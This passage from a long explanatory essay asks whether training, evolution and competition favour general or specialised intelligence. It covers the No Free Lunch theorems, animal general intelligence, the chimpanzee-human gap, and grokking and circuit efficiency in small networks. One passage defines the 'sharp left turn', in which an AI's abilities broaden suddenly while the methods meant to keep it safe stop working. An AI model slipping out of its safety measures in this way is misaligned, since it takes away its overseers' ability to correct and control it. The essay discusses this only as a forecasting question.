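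Selecting for skill may not produce intelligence, because the system with the higher score need not be the more general one. One system may owe its score to a general method and another to a huge supply of examples. Chollet thinks this problem affects research as much as gradient descent, since both will follow any shortcut that satisfies the chosen measure. Image classifiers learn to rely on surface textures when those are enough to identify the object. On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, the winning models are often so specialised for the contest that nobody can use them on the real problem behind it.

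The number of examples needed to reach a given level of skill varies enormously between tasks, however. Suppose a situation consists of several features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the table gives a good answer whenever it has a stored case within 0.1 on every feature. Five values cover the range of each feature, and the table needs a case for every combination of values. That is 25 cases for two features, about 9.8 million for ten, and about 95 trillion for twenty. A simulator can generate examples of a game continuously, but people have to collect examples of driving on actual roads. Chollet cites a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a network to learn to drive by imitation.

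He concludes that developers who want generality must optimise for it directly. But his own example suggests that competition to build more skilful systems can partly select for generality too. Where nobody can afford enough data, systems that generalise further will perform better in new situations, and developers who test for that will keep those systems. Gradient descent cannot select for generality in this way, because it uses only the training cases, which a narrow solution may handle perfectly.

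### Does limited capacity favour specialists?

A general system might also lose because it has to divide its resources. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that a system with finite energy will do better if it concentrates on a few tasks, because the share for each task approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. They therefore favour using different AI systems for tasks as different as predicting how proteins fold and folding laundry.

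They support this with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made dramatic gains with an architecture and training designed for that purpose. They also cite negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a network worse at another because the two compete for its capacity or pull its parameters in opposite directions. Finally, they point to results showing that, in the worst case, the computation needed to find a plan grows too fast with the size of the problem for any computer to keep up. A specialist can avoid the worst cases by handling only problems with a convenient structure.

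None of this contradicts the bitter lesson, in their view. Engineers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

The argument about dividing energy assumes that tasks have little in common. If they can share a core, a network can do far more tasks with the same capacity. In the invented figures used earlier, a separate narrow solution takes 50 units of capacity, while a shared core takes 1,000 units plus 10 for each task. A network with 10,000 units could therefore handle 200 tasks with narrow solutions, or 900 with a shared core. A specialist that uses all 10,000 units for a single task could still beat the shared network at that task, provided the extra units keep improving performance. That seems plausible for protein folding, where accuracy is hard to achieve, but much less so for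 adding two-digit numbers, where a small network can already be perfect.

Armstrong's post contains a small model in which specialists win even though breadth is valuable. He scores each mind on social, spatial and scientific intelligence and multiplies the three scores to get its power, so a serious weakness in any of them greatly reduces that power. He assumes that the first three minds in this table take equal effort to build. The last is the result of trying to merge a social specialist with a spatial one.

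| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |
| 21 | 21 | 5 | 2,205 |

The social specialist outperforms both the all-rounder and the merged mind. Armstrong chose these numbers to illustrate a possibility, so they aren't evidence that minds work this way. But the model does show that we can't judge whether general or narrow solutions will win from the value of breadth alone, without some idea of what a mind gives up to gain it.

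Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied in the comments that humans have moved into hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, before evolution could produce a specialist for any of them. This would need explaining if building a general intelligence and letting it specialise were a poor strategy. Armstrong granted that humans are extremely successful and suggested that a minimum of understanding and planning may achieve a lot. Dai's example also involves time, which the table leaves out. A specialist may be better once it exists, but a system that learns quickly can start on a new task before anyone has built the specialist.

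AlphaFold's success also reflects its developers' decision to train on proteins alone. It shows that a narrow objective can produce an excellent narrow system, but not that gradient descent would favour narrow solutions if the training data covered proteins, laundry and many other subjects.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also base their argument on the No Free Lunch theorem, which they take to mean that no general-purpose method works best for every problem. David Wolpert published the machine learning version in 1996 and, with William Macready, a version for search in 1997.

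The machine-learning version concerns a learner that sees the correct yes-or-no answers for some inputs and must predict the rest. Averaged equally over every possible way of assigning answers to the inputs, every learner gets exactly 50% of the unseen answers right, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Suppose there are four inputs, and the first three answers are all yes. Two assignments fit those answers, one with yes for the fourth input and one with no. A learner that expects the pattern to continue and a learner that expects it to break are each right in one of these two cases, so they do equally well on average. The same is true whatever the first three answers are.

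In the search version, an algorithm tries points one at a time, never repeating any, and finds out the value of an unknown function f at each. Let Φ be any measure of how well the algorithm has done after m points, based on the values it has found. For any two algorithms A and B,

Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, B)

where E is the expected value and the sum covers every possible function from a finite set of points to a finite set of values. Wolpert draws out how strange this is in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). An algorithm that looks for low values by moving downhill does no better, over all functions, than one that moves uphill.

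The theorem gives specialists no advantage either. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an introduction to the mathematics of machine learning, illustrates this by plotting how classifiers perform across all possible problems. The curves for a general-purpose classifier and a specialised one have different shapes, but the area under each is the same. So if only the average over all problems mattered, there would be no reason to build a protein specialist instead of a generalist, or to build any classifier at all.

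The theorem does establish that a method can beat chance only if it suits the problems it meets. Goldfeder and colleagues say this too, but it does not follow that those problems must be few. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes a sharper version for search. If all the functions in a set are equally likely, every algorithm has the same average performance over the set exactly when the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling which points get which values in any of its functions always produces another function in the set. To meet this condition, a collection of height maps would have to include every possible rearrangement of each map's squares, so that mountain peaks stood next to sea level as often as next to other peaks. Real maps are not like this, and Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problems people meet in practice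 are unlikely to form such a set.

Goldblum and colleagues make a similar argument about data. Almost all of the datasets that the theorem averages over are random noise, which is very hard to compress. At most about one random string of bits in a million has a description at least 21 bits shorter than itself. Real datasets compress well, and neural networks tend to be biased towards simple patterns, so the same kind of network may suit very different problems. To test this, they turned each row in tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into an image, with one pixel for each feature. They trained convolutional networks, a type designed for photographs, to classify the images. The networks performed well even though the arrangement of the pixels had no meaning, and their bias towards simple solutions accounted for nearly all of this success.

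They conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in discussions of how much to tailor a model to its problem. Wolpert would not go that far. He denies that the theorems recommend treating all problems as equally likely, but he insists that showing they are not equally likely isn't enough to choose an algorithm. Someone must also show that the algorithm fits the problems that do arise. He had already given a similar answer to an earlier argument from simplicity, replying that it assumes short programs are more likely to be right, which is consistent with the theorem. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) instead puts the burden of proof on Wolpert, whose 1996 paper treated equal weights for all problems as the average case. It argues that his critics should have asked him to justify that choice, but they mostly tried to justify some other weighting.

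This dispute hardly matters for the question of specialisation, though. Both sides accept that a method can do well on a broad class of problems if the problems share a structure that the method exploits. The experiments with tables are evidence that many real problems do share one, so the theorem is no longer an argument against general learning methods.

Goldblum and colleagues showed that one type of learner suits many problems, but this does not mean that training will make a single network general. They trained a fresh network on each table, and a network that has learned to predict airline delays cannot do much else. They also note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can do only a limited amount of computation per input. On some problems with a simple recursive structure, this limit prevents transformers from running the simple algorithm that would always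 work, and they instead learn shortcuts that fail on new cases.

### Is human intelligence general?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans, the usual example of general intelligence, are not generally intelligent. Evolution fitted humans for survival in the physical world, so walking and seeing feel easy to us and chess feels hard. The reverse is true for computers, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that beats him. Humans also cannot navigate by echoes, as bats do. Goldfeder and colleagues think we feel general because we cannot perceive our own blind spots.

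LeCun had put the point more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025, saying there was "no such thing as general intelligence". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but his claim was about what the brain's architecture could learn in principle. He regards human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. In his view, brains and models could therefore learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was also impressed that brains evolved for hunting and gathering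 had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines. They answer that even if brains are, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is surely true, but most possible problems interest no one. They propose that AI should aim for a system that can learn to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. Most people would call such a system generally intelligent, so much of the disagreement is about what "general intelligence" means.

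Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is also little help in working out what training selects for. Almost any programming language can express every possible computation, but someone still has to write the programs. Similarly, a network's architecture might allow it to learn science and engineering, but if its training rewards only good chess moves, nothing pushes gradient descent towards anything more. His remark about hunting and gathering is more relevant, because it describes a process that selected for one set of tasks and produced the ability to do many others.

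## What does the evolution of intelligence show?

Before large AI models existed, natural selection was the only known source of human-level general intelligence, so both sides of the debate cite it. One side notes that humans evolved as hunter-gatherers but can learn calculus, and the other that natural selection also produced millions of species that can't. Biologists have a similar dispute over whether minds consist mainly of specialised parts.

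### Specialised instincts or general problem-solving?

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, hold that the human mind consists largely of dedicated mechanisms, each of which evolved to solve a problem our ancestors faced repeatedly. Such a mechanism works quickly and comes with the information it needs. General mechanisms, they write, "achieve generality only at the price of broad ineptitude". They also argue that a purely general problem-solver could not tell which problems matter or when it had solved one, and that nearly all of the countless things it could do at any moment would be useless.

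In *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, Chiappe and MacDonald (2003) accept that argument but think motivation overcomes the difficulty it raises. A hungry child knows it has succeeded when the hunger stops, whatever method it used. It can cry for a parent, copy a sibling or make a plan, and then repeat what worked. A few inborn goals therefore allow very general ways of reaching them, much as a reward does in reinforcement learning.

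In their view, general mechanisms are useful when problems are new, because evolution cannot have produced a dedicated solution to a problem that no ancestor faced. European pollen records show forest and cold steppe replacing each other repeatedly over the past million years, sometimes within decades. Human brains grew most when the climate varied most, but this is only a correlation in one lineage. More direct evidence comes from the biologist Bernd Heinrich, who hung meat from a perch on a long string. To reach the meat, a raven had to pull up some string with its beak, hold it down with a foot, and repeat. Each movement may be innate, but the sequence was new, and some ravens worked it out suddenly, without gradual trial and error.

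Human reasoning seems to use both general and specialised mechanisms. In a well-known puzzle, people see four cards and must decide which to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". Only 10–20% choose correctly, but over 75% succeed when the puzzle involves a realistic social situation. Cosmides and Tooby attribute this difference to a dedicated mechanism for catching cheats. In Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman describes a study in which he and his colleagues gave people 70 such problems about social exchange, physical danger or arbitrary rules. More people solved the first two kinds, as Cosmides and Tooby would predict. But people who scored higher on tests of general intelligence were more accurate on all three.

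### Do animals have general intelligence?

In humans, scores on nearly all mental tests are positively correlated, and a single statistical factor, known as *g*, accounts for about 40% of the variation between people. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in other species. If an animal's mind consisted of separate instincts, we would have little reason to expect a mouse that is good at mazes to also be good at telling smells apart.

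*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviewed the evidence for general intelligence (*g*) in animals. In mice, *g* usually accounts for 30–40% of the variation in test performance, and differences in fearfulness or physical fitness do not explain it. Mice with a high *g* were also better at working out what an unfamiliar item meant by ruling out the familiar ones. Among 62 primate species, those that innovated more also tended to use more tools and learn more from each other, and species with larger brains did more of all three. Results within the great apes are less consistent. One study found *g* in 99 chimpanzees, but an earlier one did not find it in 106 chimpanzees or in 105 human two-year-olds who took the same tests. Since *g* is well established in humans, the earlier study's tests may have been unable to detect it.

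Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of abilities. The average was 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. They regard this as relatively weak support for general intelligence. At the average correlation, scores on one task account for only about 3% of the variation in scores on another. If scores follow a normal distribution, an animal that scores above average on one task has a 56% chance of doing so on another.

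This result is less at odds with the mouse studies than it appears. If every pair among k tasks has the same correlation r, the largest factor accounts for this share of the variation:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With six tasks and an average correlation of 0.185, a single factor would explain 32% of the variation in scores. It would explain 17% even if the tasks were unrelated, so a figure of 30–40% from a few tests can reflect quite weak correlations. Random error in the tests may also make the correlations look weaker than they are. If it accounted for half the variation in every score, the true average correlation would be 0.37.

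Even a strong *g* would not prove that animals have a general reasoning mechanism. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that *g* is a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait. A mutation that damaged the whole brain would lower every score, so scores would correlate even if the abilities had nothing else in common. Scores might also correlate because separate abilities help each other develop. The animal evidence therefore suggests that abilities overlap somewhat, but reveals little about why.

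### When does learning beat instinct?

The ability to learn trades off against other useful traits. *Evolutionary ecology of learning* reviews experiments in which fruit flies bred to age more slowly, or to survive poor food as larvae, became worse at learning. Natural selection should therefore favour learning only where its benefit outweighs the loss in other traits.

According to *On the Evolution of Learning*, the biologist David Stephens concluded from a 1991 model that learning is useful when the environment changes between generations but is regular within each one. An instinct works just as well if the environment never changes, and there is nothing to learn if it changes completely unpredictably.

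A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. An animal chooses between two plants, only one of which is safe to eat at any time. An animal acting on instinct always picks the same plant, while one that can learn picks whichever was safe last time. The ability to learn uses up the equivalent of 5% of the animal's meals.

| Which plant is safe | Instinct is right | Learner is right | Learner, after costs |
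|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Varies between generations, rarely within one | 50% | 95% | 90% |
| Varies randomly at every meal | 50% | 50% | 45% |

In a language model, an answer stored in the parameters is the closest thing to instinct, and in-context learning is the closest thing to learning within a lifetime. By the same logic, training should favour in-context learning when the right answer varies between documents but stays the same within each one.

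But the kind of learning that evolves may be narrow. *“Prepared learning” in bats* (2016), a post on a researcher's blog, describes an experiment published by Aimee Dunlap and Stephens in 2014, in which fruit flies had to learn where to lay their eggs. The two available sites differed in colour and smell, and the flies had to avoid the type they had previously found paired with bitter quinine. Colour was the better guide to which type to avoid for some populations, and smell was for others. After 40 generations, some populations had evolved to learn to associate quinine with colour, and others with smell. Selection had specifically improved the flies' ability to learn from the cue that had been reliable for their ancestors.

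Rats have a similar bias. They readily associate nausea with a taste but not with a light or a sound. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* attributes this to a learning mechanism tuned to natural conditions. An AI system that quickly learns its training tasks could likewise be slow to learn anything very different.

Natural selection can favour some generalisation even when it causes mistakes. A bird that avoids all striped insects after one sting will miss some harmless meals, but it doesn't have to be stung by every species. O'Connor (2015), in *Evolving to Generalize*, points out that animals of all kinds generalise, although biologists had argued that selection would eliminate any learning rule that doesn't lead to the best response in each situation. O'Connor argues that these animals trade precision for speed.

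Learning can also affect which instincts evolve. In 1987 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated 1,000 organisms, each with 20 switches. Only one of the roughly one million combinations was useful. An organism's genes fixed about half its switches as on or off, and it had 1,000 guesses in its lifetime to set the rest. The sooner it found the right combination, the more offspring it tended to have.

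Without learning, an organism with 19 of its 20 switches right would do no better than one with none right, so natural selection could not favour organisms that were partly correct. With learning, an organism born with ten correct switches and ten open ones has only 1,024 combinations to try, and about a 62% chance of finding the right one. An organism born with more correct switches will usually find it sooner. Correct genes therefore spread quickly through the population, and inborn settings replaced some of the learning. But many switches stayed open, because an organism with only a few left to set can learn them in a few guesses and gains little from being born with them already set.

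This simulation is relevant to the worry that training may never find a general planner if none of its parts is useful until the others are in place. Because organisms could learn during their lifetimes, those that started close to a solution had an advantage, which let evolution reach a solution that would otherwise have been almost impossible to find. But the target never changed, learning mostly helped to establish an instinct, and nothing in the simulation favoured a general learner.

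### Would intelligence evolve again?

General intelligence evolved without anyone planning it, but Ngo thinks this doesn't show that environments that favour it are common, because of a selection effect. Only intelligent beings can ask how common such environments are. Whether complex life leads to general intelligence on one planet in ten or one in a billion, everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it did. We can infer from our existence that the true figure is above zero, but not which of the two it is closer to.

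Some philosophers instead accept the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. This would favour the one-in-ten figure. But the assumption also implies that you should be almost certain, before looking, that the universe is full of observers, which many people find hard to accept.

Evidence from other species largely avoids the problem, because we could be here asking the question whether or not ravens were clever. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar abilities in two lineages that separated over 300 million years ago, so flexible problem-solving probably evolved more than once. This makes it more likely that moderately general abilities are easy to evolve, but we can infer much less from it about the abilities needed for science.

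To consider how common easy paths to general intelligence are, Ngo imagines giving another species as many neurons as humans have, without making its brain heavier or making it use more energy. The species keeps the same body, but its brain can evolve for about another hundred million years without human contact. If easy paths are common, many species should become generally intelligent. Ngo expects that most would gain some narrow skills useful in their own environment and never discover scientific laws. Many animals are too solitary to benefit much from language, and others have no hands with which to use complex tools. Some might quickly become so good at exploiting other animals that they would gain little from further intelligence.

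One reader summed up the argument with elephants, which are social and long-lived, have huge brains, and can handle objects, but never became as intelligent as humans. Ngo replied that this outcome is weak evidence, because if elephants had become that intelligent, they would now be wondering why primates hadn't. He claims instead that elephants wouldn't have become that intelligent. He admits that even the thought experiment doesn't fully escape the selection effect, because other animals share much of our history, including sexual selection and the limited storage capacity of DNA, and either might have been essential to our intelligence.

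Nobody can run this experiment, so Ngo's answer is a judgement, though his reasons are plausible. They mostly concern what is worth learning for an animal, given its body and social life. AI developers can change some of the corresponding conditions for AI, as Byrnes noted about language.

### What changed between chimpanzees and humans?

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about six million years ago, but only humans have built rockets. Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about the reason in a written debate in 2021. According to Ngo, Yudkowsky thinks our ancestors' way of thinking changed sharply, giving them a core of general intelligence that they could easily apply to a wide range of tasks. If AI systems undergo a similar change, their abilities could broaden suddenly.

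Ngo considers a major change in the underlying algorithms unlikely, because human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and had so little time to diverge. He builds on a suggestion by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, that chimpanzee evolution did not mainly select for things like technological development. Ngo thinks this is because chimpanzees' ancestors had no culture that accumulated across generations. A talent for inventing tools is much more useful to an animal that can start from its predecessors' best tools and pass on its own improvements.

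Such a culture depends heavily on accurate copying. If learners get each step of a ten-step technique right 90% of the time, only 35% of them will get the whole technique right. If they get each step right 99% of the time, 90% will. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make a large difference to what a group retains. Carl Shulman, who commented on the debate, pointed out that fewer errors per step could also disproportionately improve a single mind's long chains of reasoning. So a sudden jump in results doesn't have to come from a new way of thinking.

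The tests of toddlers and chimpanzees fit Ngo's explanation fairly well. Children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but much better on social problems such as learning from others. Because the children were so young, the tests can't rule out a difference in physical reasoning that appears later.

Beth Barnes, another AI researcher, questioned how far the comparison applies to AI. Predicting the world may have more in common with influencing it than surviving among chimpanzees has with doing science, so a system trained for prediction might adapt to new tasks more easily than a chimpanzee would. Yudkowsky said he had a more detailed account of what current AI lacked but would not publish it because it might help people build AGI, which makes his side of the argument hard to assess. Ngo's explanation requires fewer assumptions.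 It implies that AI will not get a comparable boost from acquiring culture, since language models learn from human culture from the start.

### Is gradient descent like evolution?

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human history is no guide to how suddenly AI will progress. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted point at which an AI system's abilities rapidly extend to many new domains while the methods meant to keep it safe stop working.

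Pope describes evolution as two learning processes, one inside the other. Natural selection slowly adjusts genes, and each brain learns during its lifetime. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while natural selection completes one round. In most species, nearly everything a brain learns disappears when the animal dies. Human culture saves some of it, and even if only one part in 10,000 survives, knowledge will accumulate about 100,000 times faster than through genes. Human progress could therefore speed up enormously without any sudden improvement in brains.

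AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, and gradient descent stores what the model learns directly in its parameters, so they don't leave a comparable resource unused. A new model usually starts from scratch, but it also gets far more computing power than the last, so reusing the old model's training would add relatively little. Researchers have tried putting one learning process inside another, and one such method used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner process as in the outer one. Later work got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation. Pope still thinks AI could advance very fast if it did AI research or collected its own training data.

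He concludes that if the mechanism behind humanity's sudden progress does not apply to AI, nobody should cite evolution when forecasting the speed of AI development. This seems right about speed, but other inferences do not depend on that mechanism. Evolution still shows that a process of small changes, with no foresight, can produce general intelligence in at least one environment. Stephens's condition depends instead on how predictable the environment is and on the drawbacks of learning, so it should apply to any process that can either fix a response in advance or leave the system to learn it.

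However, natural selection probably favoured general learners more strongly than gradient descent does. The human genome holds about six billion bits and the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genome could not specify most of what an adult knows, even if that knowledge never changed. Gradient descent can set every parameter of a network individually, so it can produce large tables of memorised answers that natural selection could not. The evolution of general learners is therefore weaker evidence about training than it first appears.

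Pope attributes the breadth of human intelligence to people gradually adding to what later generations could learn from, especially through science, and not to a small change in the brain's architecture. Developers can copy much of this by training models on what people have written down, without repeating human evolution.

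## When do small networks learn a general rule?

Gradient descent can lead networks to memorise answers or to learn a general rule. To find out when they learn a rule, researchers train small networks on problems that have both a narrow solution and a general one. The two solutions give different answers on unseen examples, so researchers can tell which one a network has learned.

### From memorised answers to a rule

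Many of these experiments use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, for instance, 60 + 70 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. The numbers from 0 to 112 form 12,769 ordered pairs, so researchers can train a network on some of the sums and test it on the rest.

In 2021 Alethea Power and colleagues found that a network can get every training example right but fail on examples it wasn't trained on, then learn to get those right after much more training. They called this grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical run with a one-layer transformer. The network had memorised its training sums by step 200, but its loss on other sums only began to fall at about step 3,500. It generalised well by step 6,000.

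Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network has learned by the end. It treats each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. The score it gives to a possible answer c is

Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where a and b are the numbers to add and k takes a few whole-number values, which differ from run to run. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine has its highest possible value of 1. For 60 + 70, the wrong answer 18 gets almost the same score as 17 when k is 1 (0.998), but a much lower one when k is 50 (−0.94). With several values of k, the right answer therefore stands out, and the method works for all 12,769 pairs.

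### Why does the rule take over?

It is odd that a network with perfect training accuracy should change at all. But its loss can still fall, because the loss depends on how far the right answer's score exceeds the others, and larger parameters produce larger scores. Most of these experiments also use weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Training then minimises

L = L_pred + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where L_pred measures errors in the predictions, ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters), and α sets the strength of the penalty.

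Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from a small parameter norm. If the general circuit is more efficient than the one that memorises answers, gradient descent can reduce the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one. The general circuit takes longer to learn, so the network generalises only after a delay. In a simple simulation with two circuits, the general one never grew when they made it the less efficient of the two. When they made both equally quick to learn, it grew from the start and the delay disappeared.

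Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, whereas a circuit that implements the rule already covers new examples and need not change. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size above which the rule becomes more efficient than memorising. This is similar to the break-even number of tasks, but measured in examples.

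To measure how large a parameter norm memorisation and the general rule each require, researchers trained some networks on sums with random answers, which a network can only memorise. They trained others on so much real data that the rule produced nearly all of the output. To reach the same score, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, while the others needed about the same norm whatever the size of the dataset.

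Their theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. They trained networks on all the sums, then continued training on only a small part of them. The rule still fit all the remaining sums, but when there were few enough of them, the networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero. This happened at the same dataset size however strong the weight decay was. The theory predicts this because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on the memorising circuit and the general one in the same proportion. They saw similar reversals in many other arithmetic and permutation tasks.

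The two circuits should be about equally efficient when the training set is close to the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six ended up with a mixture of the two circuits that got only some of the unseen sums right. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully.

These predictions are impressive because nobody had reported either the return to memorising or the partial version of grokking. But the critical dataset size depends on where training starts. One network that started from random parameters reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already learned the rule kept about that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. On small datasets, starting from the rule also led to a lower training loss than starting at random, so gradient descent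 from a random start had missed a better solution.

The theory is also incomplete, because grokking can occur without weight decay, although it is slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has some built-in bias with an effect similar to weight decay. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reports that grokking also occurs in simple linear models, for which researchers can calculate how long it will take. A delay alone therefore does not show that two circuits are competing inside a network.

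### Other explanations of grokking

Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, suggested that training favours general circuits because more examples reinforce them. A circuit that stores the answer to one example gains strength only when that example comes up, and the other examples tend to degrade it. A circuit that handles a thousand examples gains strength from all of them. By "general", Pope means only that a circuit predicts many training examples correctly, so it might still fail on new ones.

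In this account, small circuits gradually merge into larger ones. For multiplication modulo 113, a network might first learn that the answer is the ordinary product when that product is below 113, so 7 × 9 is 63. Another circuit might subtract 113 from products between 113 and 225, which gives 19 for 12 × 11. The network would eventually arrive at the full rule by combining partial rules like these.

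Rohin Shah, later one of Varma's co-authors, offered a rival explanation. Memorising requires a complicated function, so gradient descent gets only as far as giving each right answer a probability of, say, 95%. It then moves around more or less at random until it finds the general rule, which is simple enough for gradient descent to raise that probability to 99% very quickly. Shah suggested in a reply to Pope that modular arithmetic might be unusual in having only two solutions, with nothing partly general in between. He thought most networks probably do merge shallow circuits step by step, which is why their loss usually falls smoothly.

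Shah predicted that if a network had already found the rule and only needed to become more confident in it, larger training steps would speed up the process. Tom Lieberum, another commenter, tested this on modular addition, and making the steps ten times larger shortened the grokking stage from about 1,700 steps to 150. But larger steps never helped on a permutation task, and on modular division, steps five times larger destroyed the network's progress. In Pope's own runs, steps 50 times larger helped, but steps ten times larger stopped the network from converging. Shah accepted that the prediction had failed.

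Pope also pointed out that in one of Power's runs, accuracy on unseen examples took about three-quarters of the training run to rise, which does not look like a sudden discovery. Nanda and colleagues later supported this view by finding that the general circuit grows smoothly, starting well before test accuracy jumps. But reinforcement alone does not easily explain why a network loses the rule when researchers remove examples. If 500 examples are left, the rule still works for all 500 and each memorised answer for only one, so the rule should keep its advantage. Circuit efficiency explains this reversal, so it is the better account of which solution the network ends up with.

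Pope's idea may still help to explain how training arrives at a general rule. In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose something similar for large language models. They argue that when several examples push the parameters in the same direction, training finds a solution that those examples share, and that such a solution tends to generalise. They report that this helps to explain how circuits emerge.

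The post *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* is less optimistic. It argues that once a network has a workable solution, a small improvement is usually easier to find than a replacement, even a simpler one. Suppose that each parameter is either on or off. Finding the right settings for 20 parameters at once could take about a million tries. If the parameters form two groups of ten, and each group is useful by itself, the search needs only about 2,000. Gradient descent should also learn a solution much more easily in separately useful pieces, although it is not a blind search. The post therefore predicts that networks will contain many shallow circuits and heuristics working side by side.

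The post tested this with images that each combined a handwritten digit and a pattern. The digit and the pattern always had the same label, so a network could succeed by recognising either. It learned both at similar rates, and disabling the circuit for either one raised the loss. This makes sense if neither circuit is perfect. If each recognises 90% of the images and they fail independently, a network with both has to guess on 1% of images instead of 10%.

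Grokking can fit this view even though the network replaces a solution that already works. With weight decay, every small shift from memorised answers to the rule can lower the total loss immediately. The network can therefore learn the rule through a series of small improvements, provided that a partly built version is already useful. A general planner whose parts are useless until all are in place would not have this advantage. The improvements are also not always as separate as the post's theory suggests. In its modular addition networks, circuits for different values of k often formed in groups of two or three.

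### Does a larger network memorise more?

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that some networks with more than enough capacity to memorise their training data learned the general rule without memorising first. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of all the examples of modular division. In separate tests, they found that such networks can store about 0.785 bits of random information per parameter. At that rate, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to memorise the training half for the modulus 113.

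Song and Ye explain this as a race. They measured how long each network took to learn the rule, and how long it took to memorise an equal amount of random data. The number of passes through the data needed for memorising was roughly

T = 12.1 × e^(11.1f)

where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. If the data would fill half the network, memorising takes about 3,100 passes. If they would fill only a tenth, it takes about 37. Larger networks also learn the rule faster, but the improvement is much smaller. Memorising therefore overtakes the rule at some size, and this size is correlated with the one at which grokking begins, although the two do not match exactly.

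The balance also changes with the amount of data. Song and Ye ran experiments with moduli up to 139 and predicted that, above about 168, networks of any given size would not consistently memorise before generalising. They then tried 197 and 199, and at every network size at least one of the ten runs showed no delay between fitting the training examples and generalising.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, also found that the amount of data mattered more than network size. Across 384 combinations of settings in simple networks with two hidden layers, doubling the data made the networks generalise about four times sooner, while doubling their width made them generalise only about 1.2 times sooner. The formula fitted to these results left about a quarter of the variation unexplained. Still, both studies suggest that adding examples of a task with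 a simple rule makes a network learn the rule sooner, and that spare capacity does not necessarily prevent it from learning the rule.

### Learning how to learn

A network that has grokked modular addition can do only one task. To be adaptable, it would have to handle tasks that were not in its training data. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tested when a network can do this. They turned a standard collection of handwritten digits into many tasks by scrambling the images and shuffling the labels. In one task, for example, every 3 might have the label 7, and all the images would be scrambled in the same way. A transformer received up to 100 images from one task in sequence and had to label each one, given the earlier images and their labels.

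What the transformer learned depended on the number of training tasks. With few tasks, it memorised them all and did no better at the end of a sequence than at the start. With more, it used the labelled images to identify which training task it had been given, but this did not help with new tasks. With more still, it could learn new tasks from the examples in its input. In the main experiments, this took at least 8,192 (2^13) tasks and a large enough network. The standard transformer had four layers and a width of 256.

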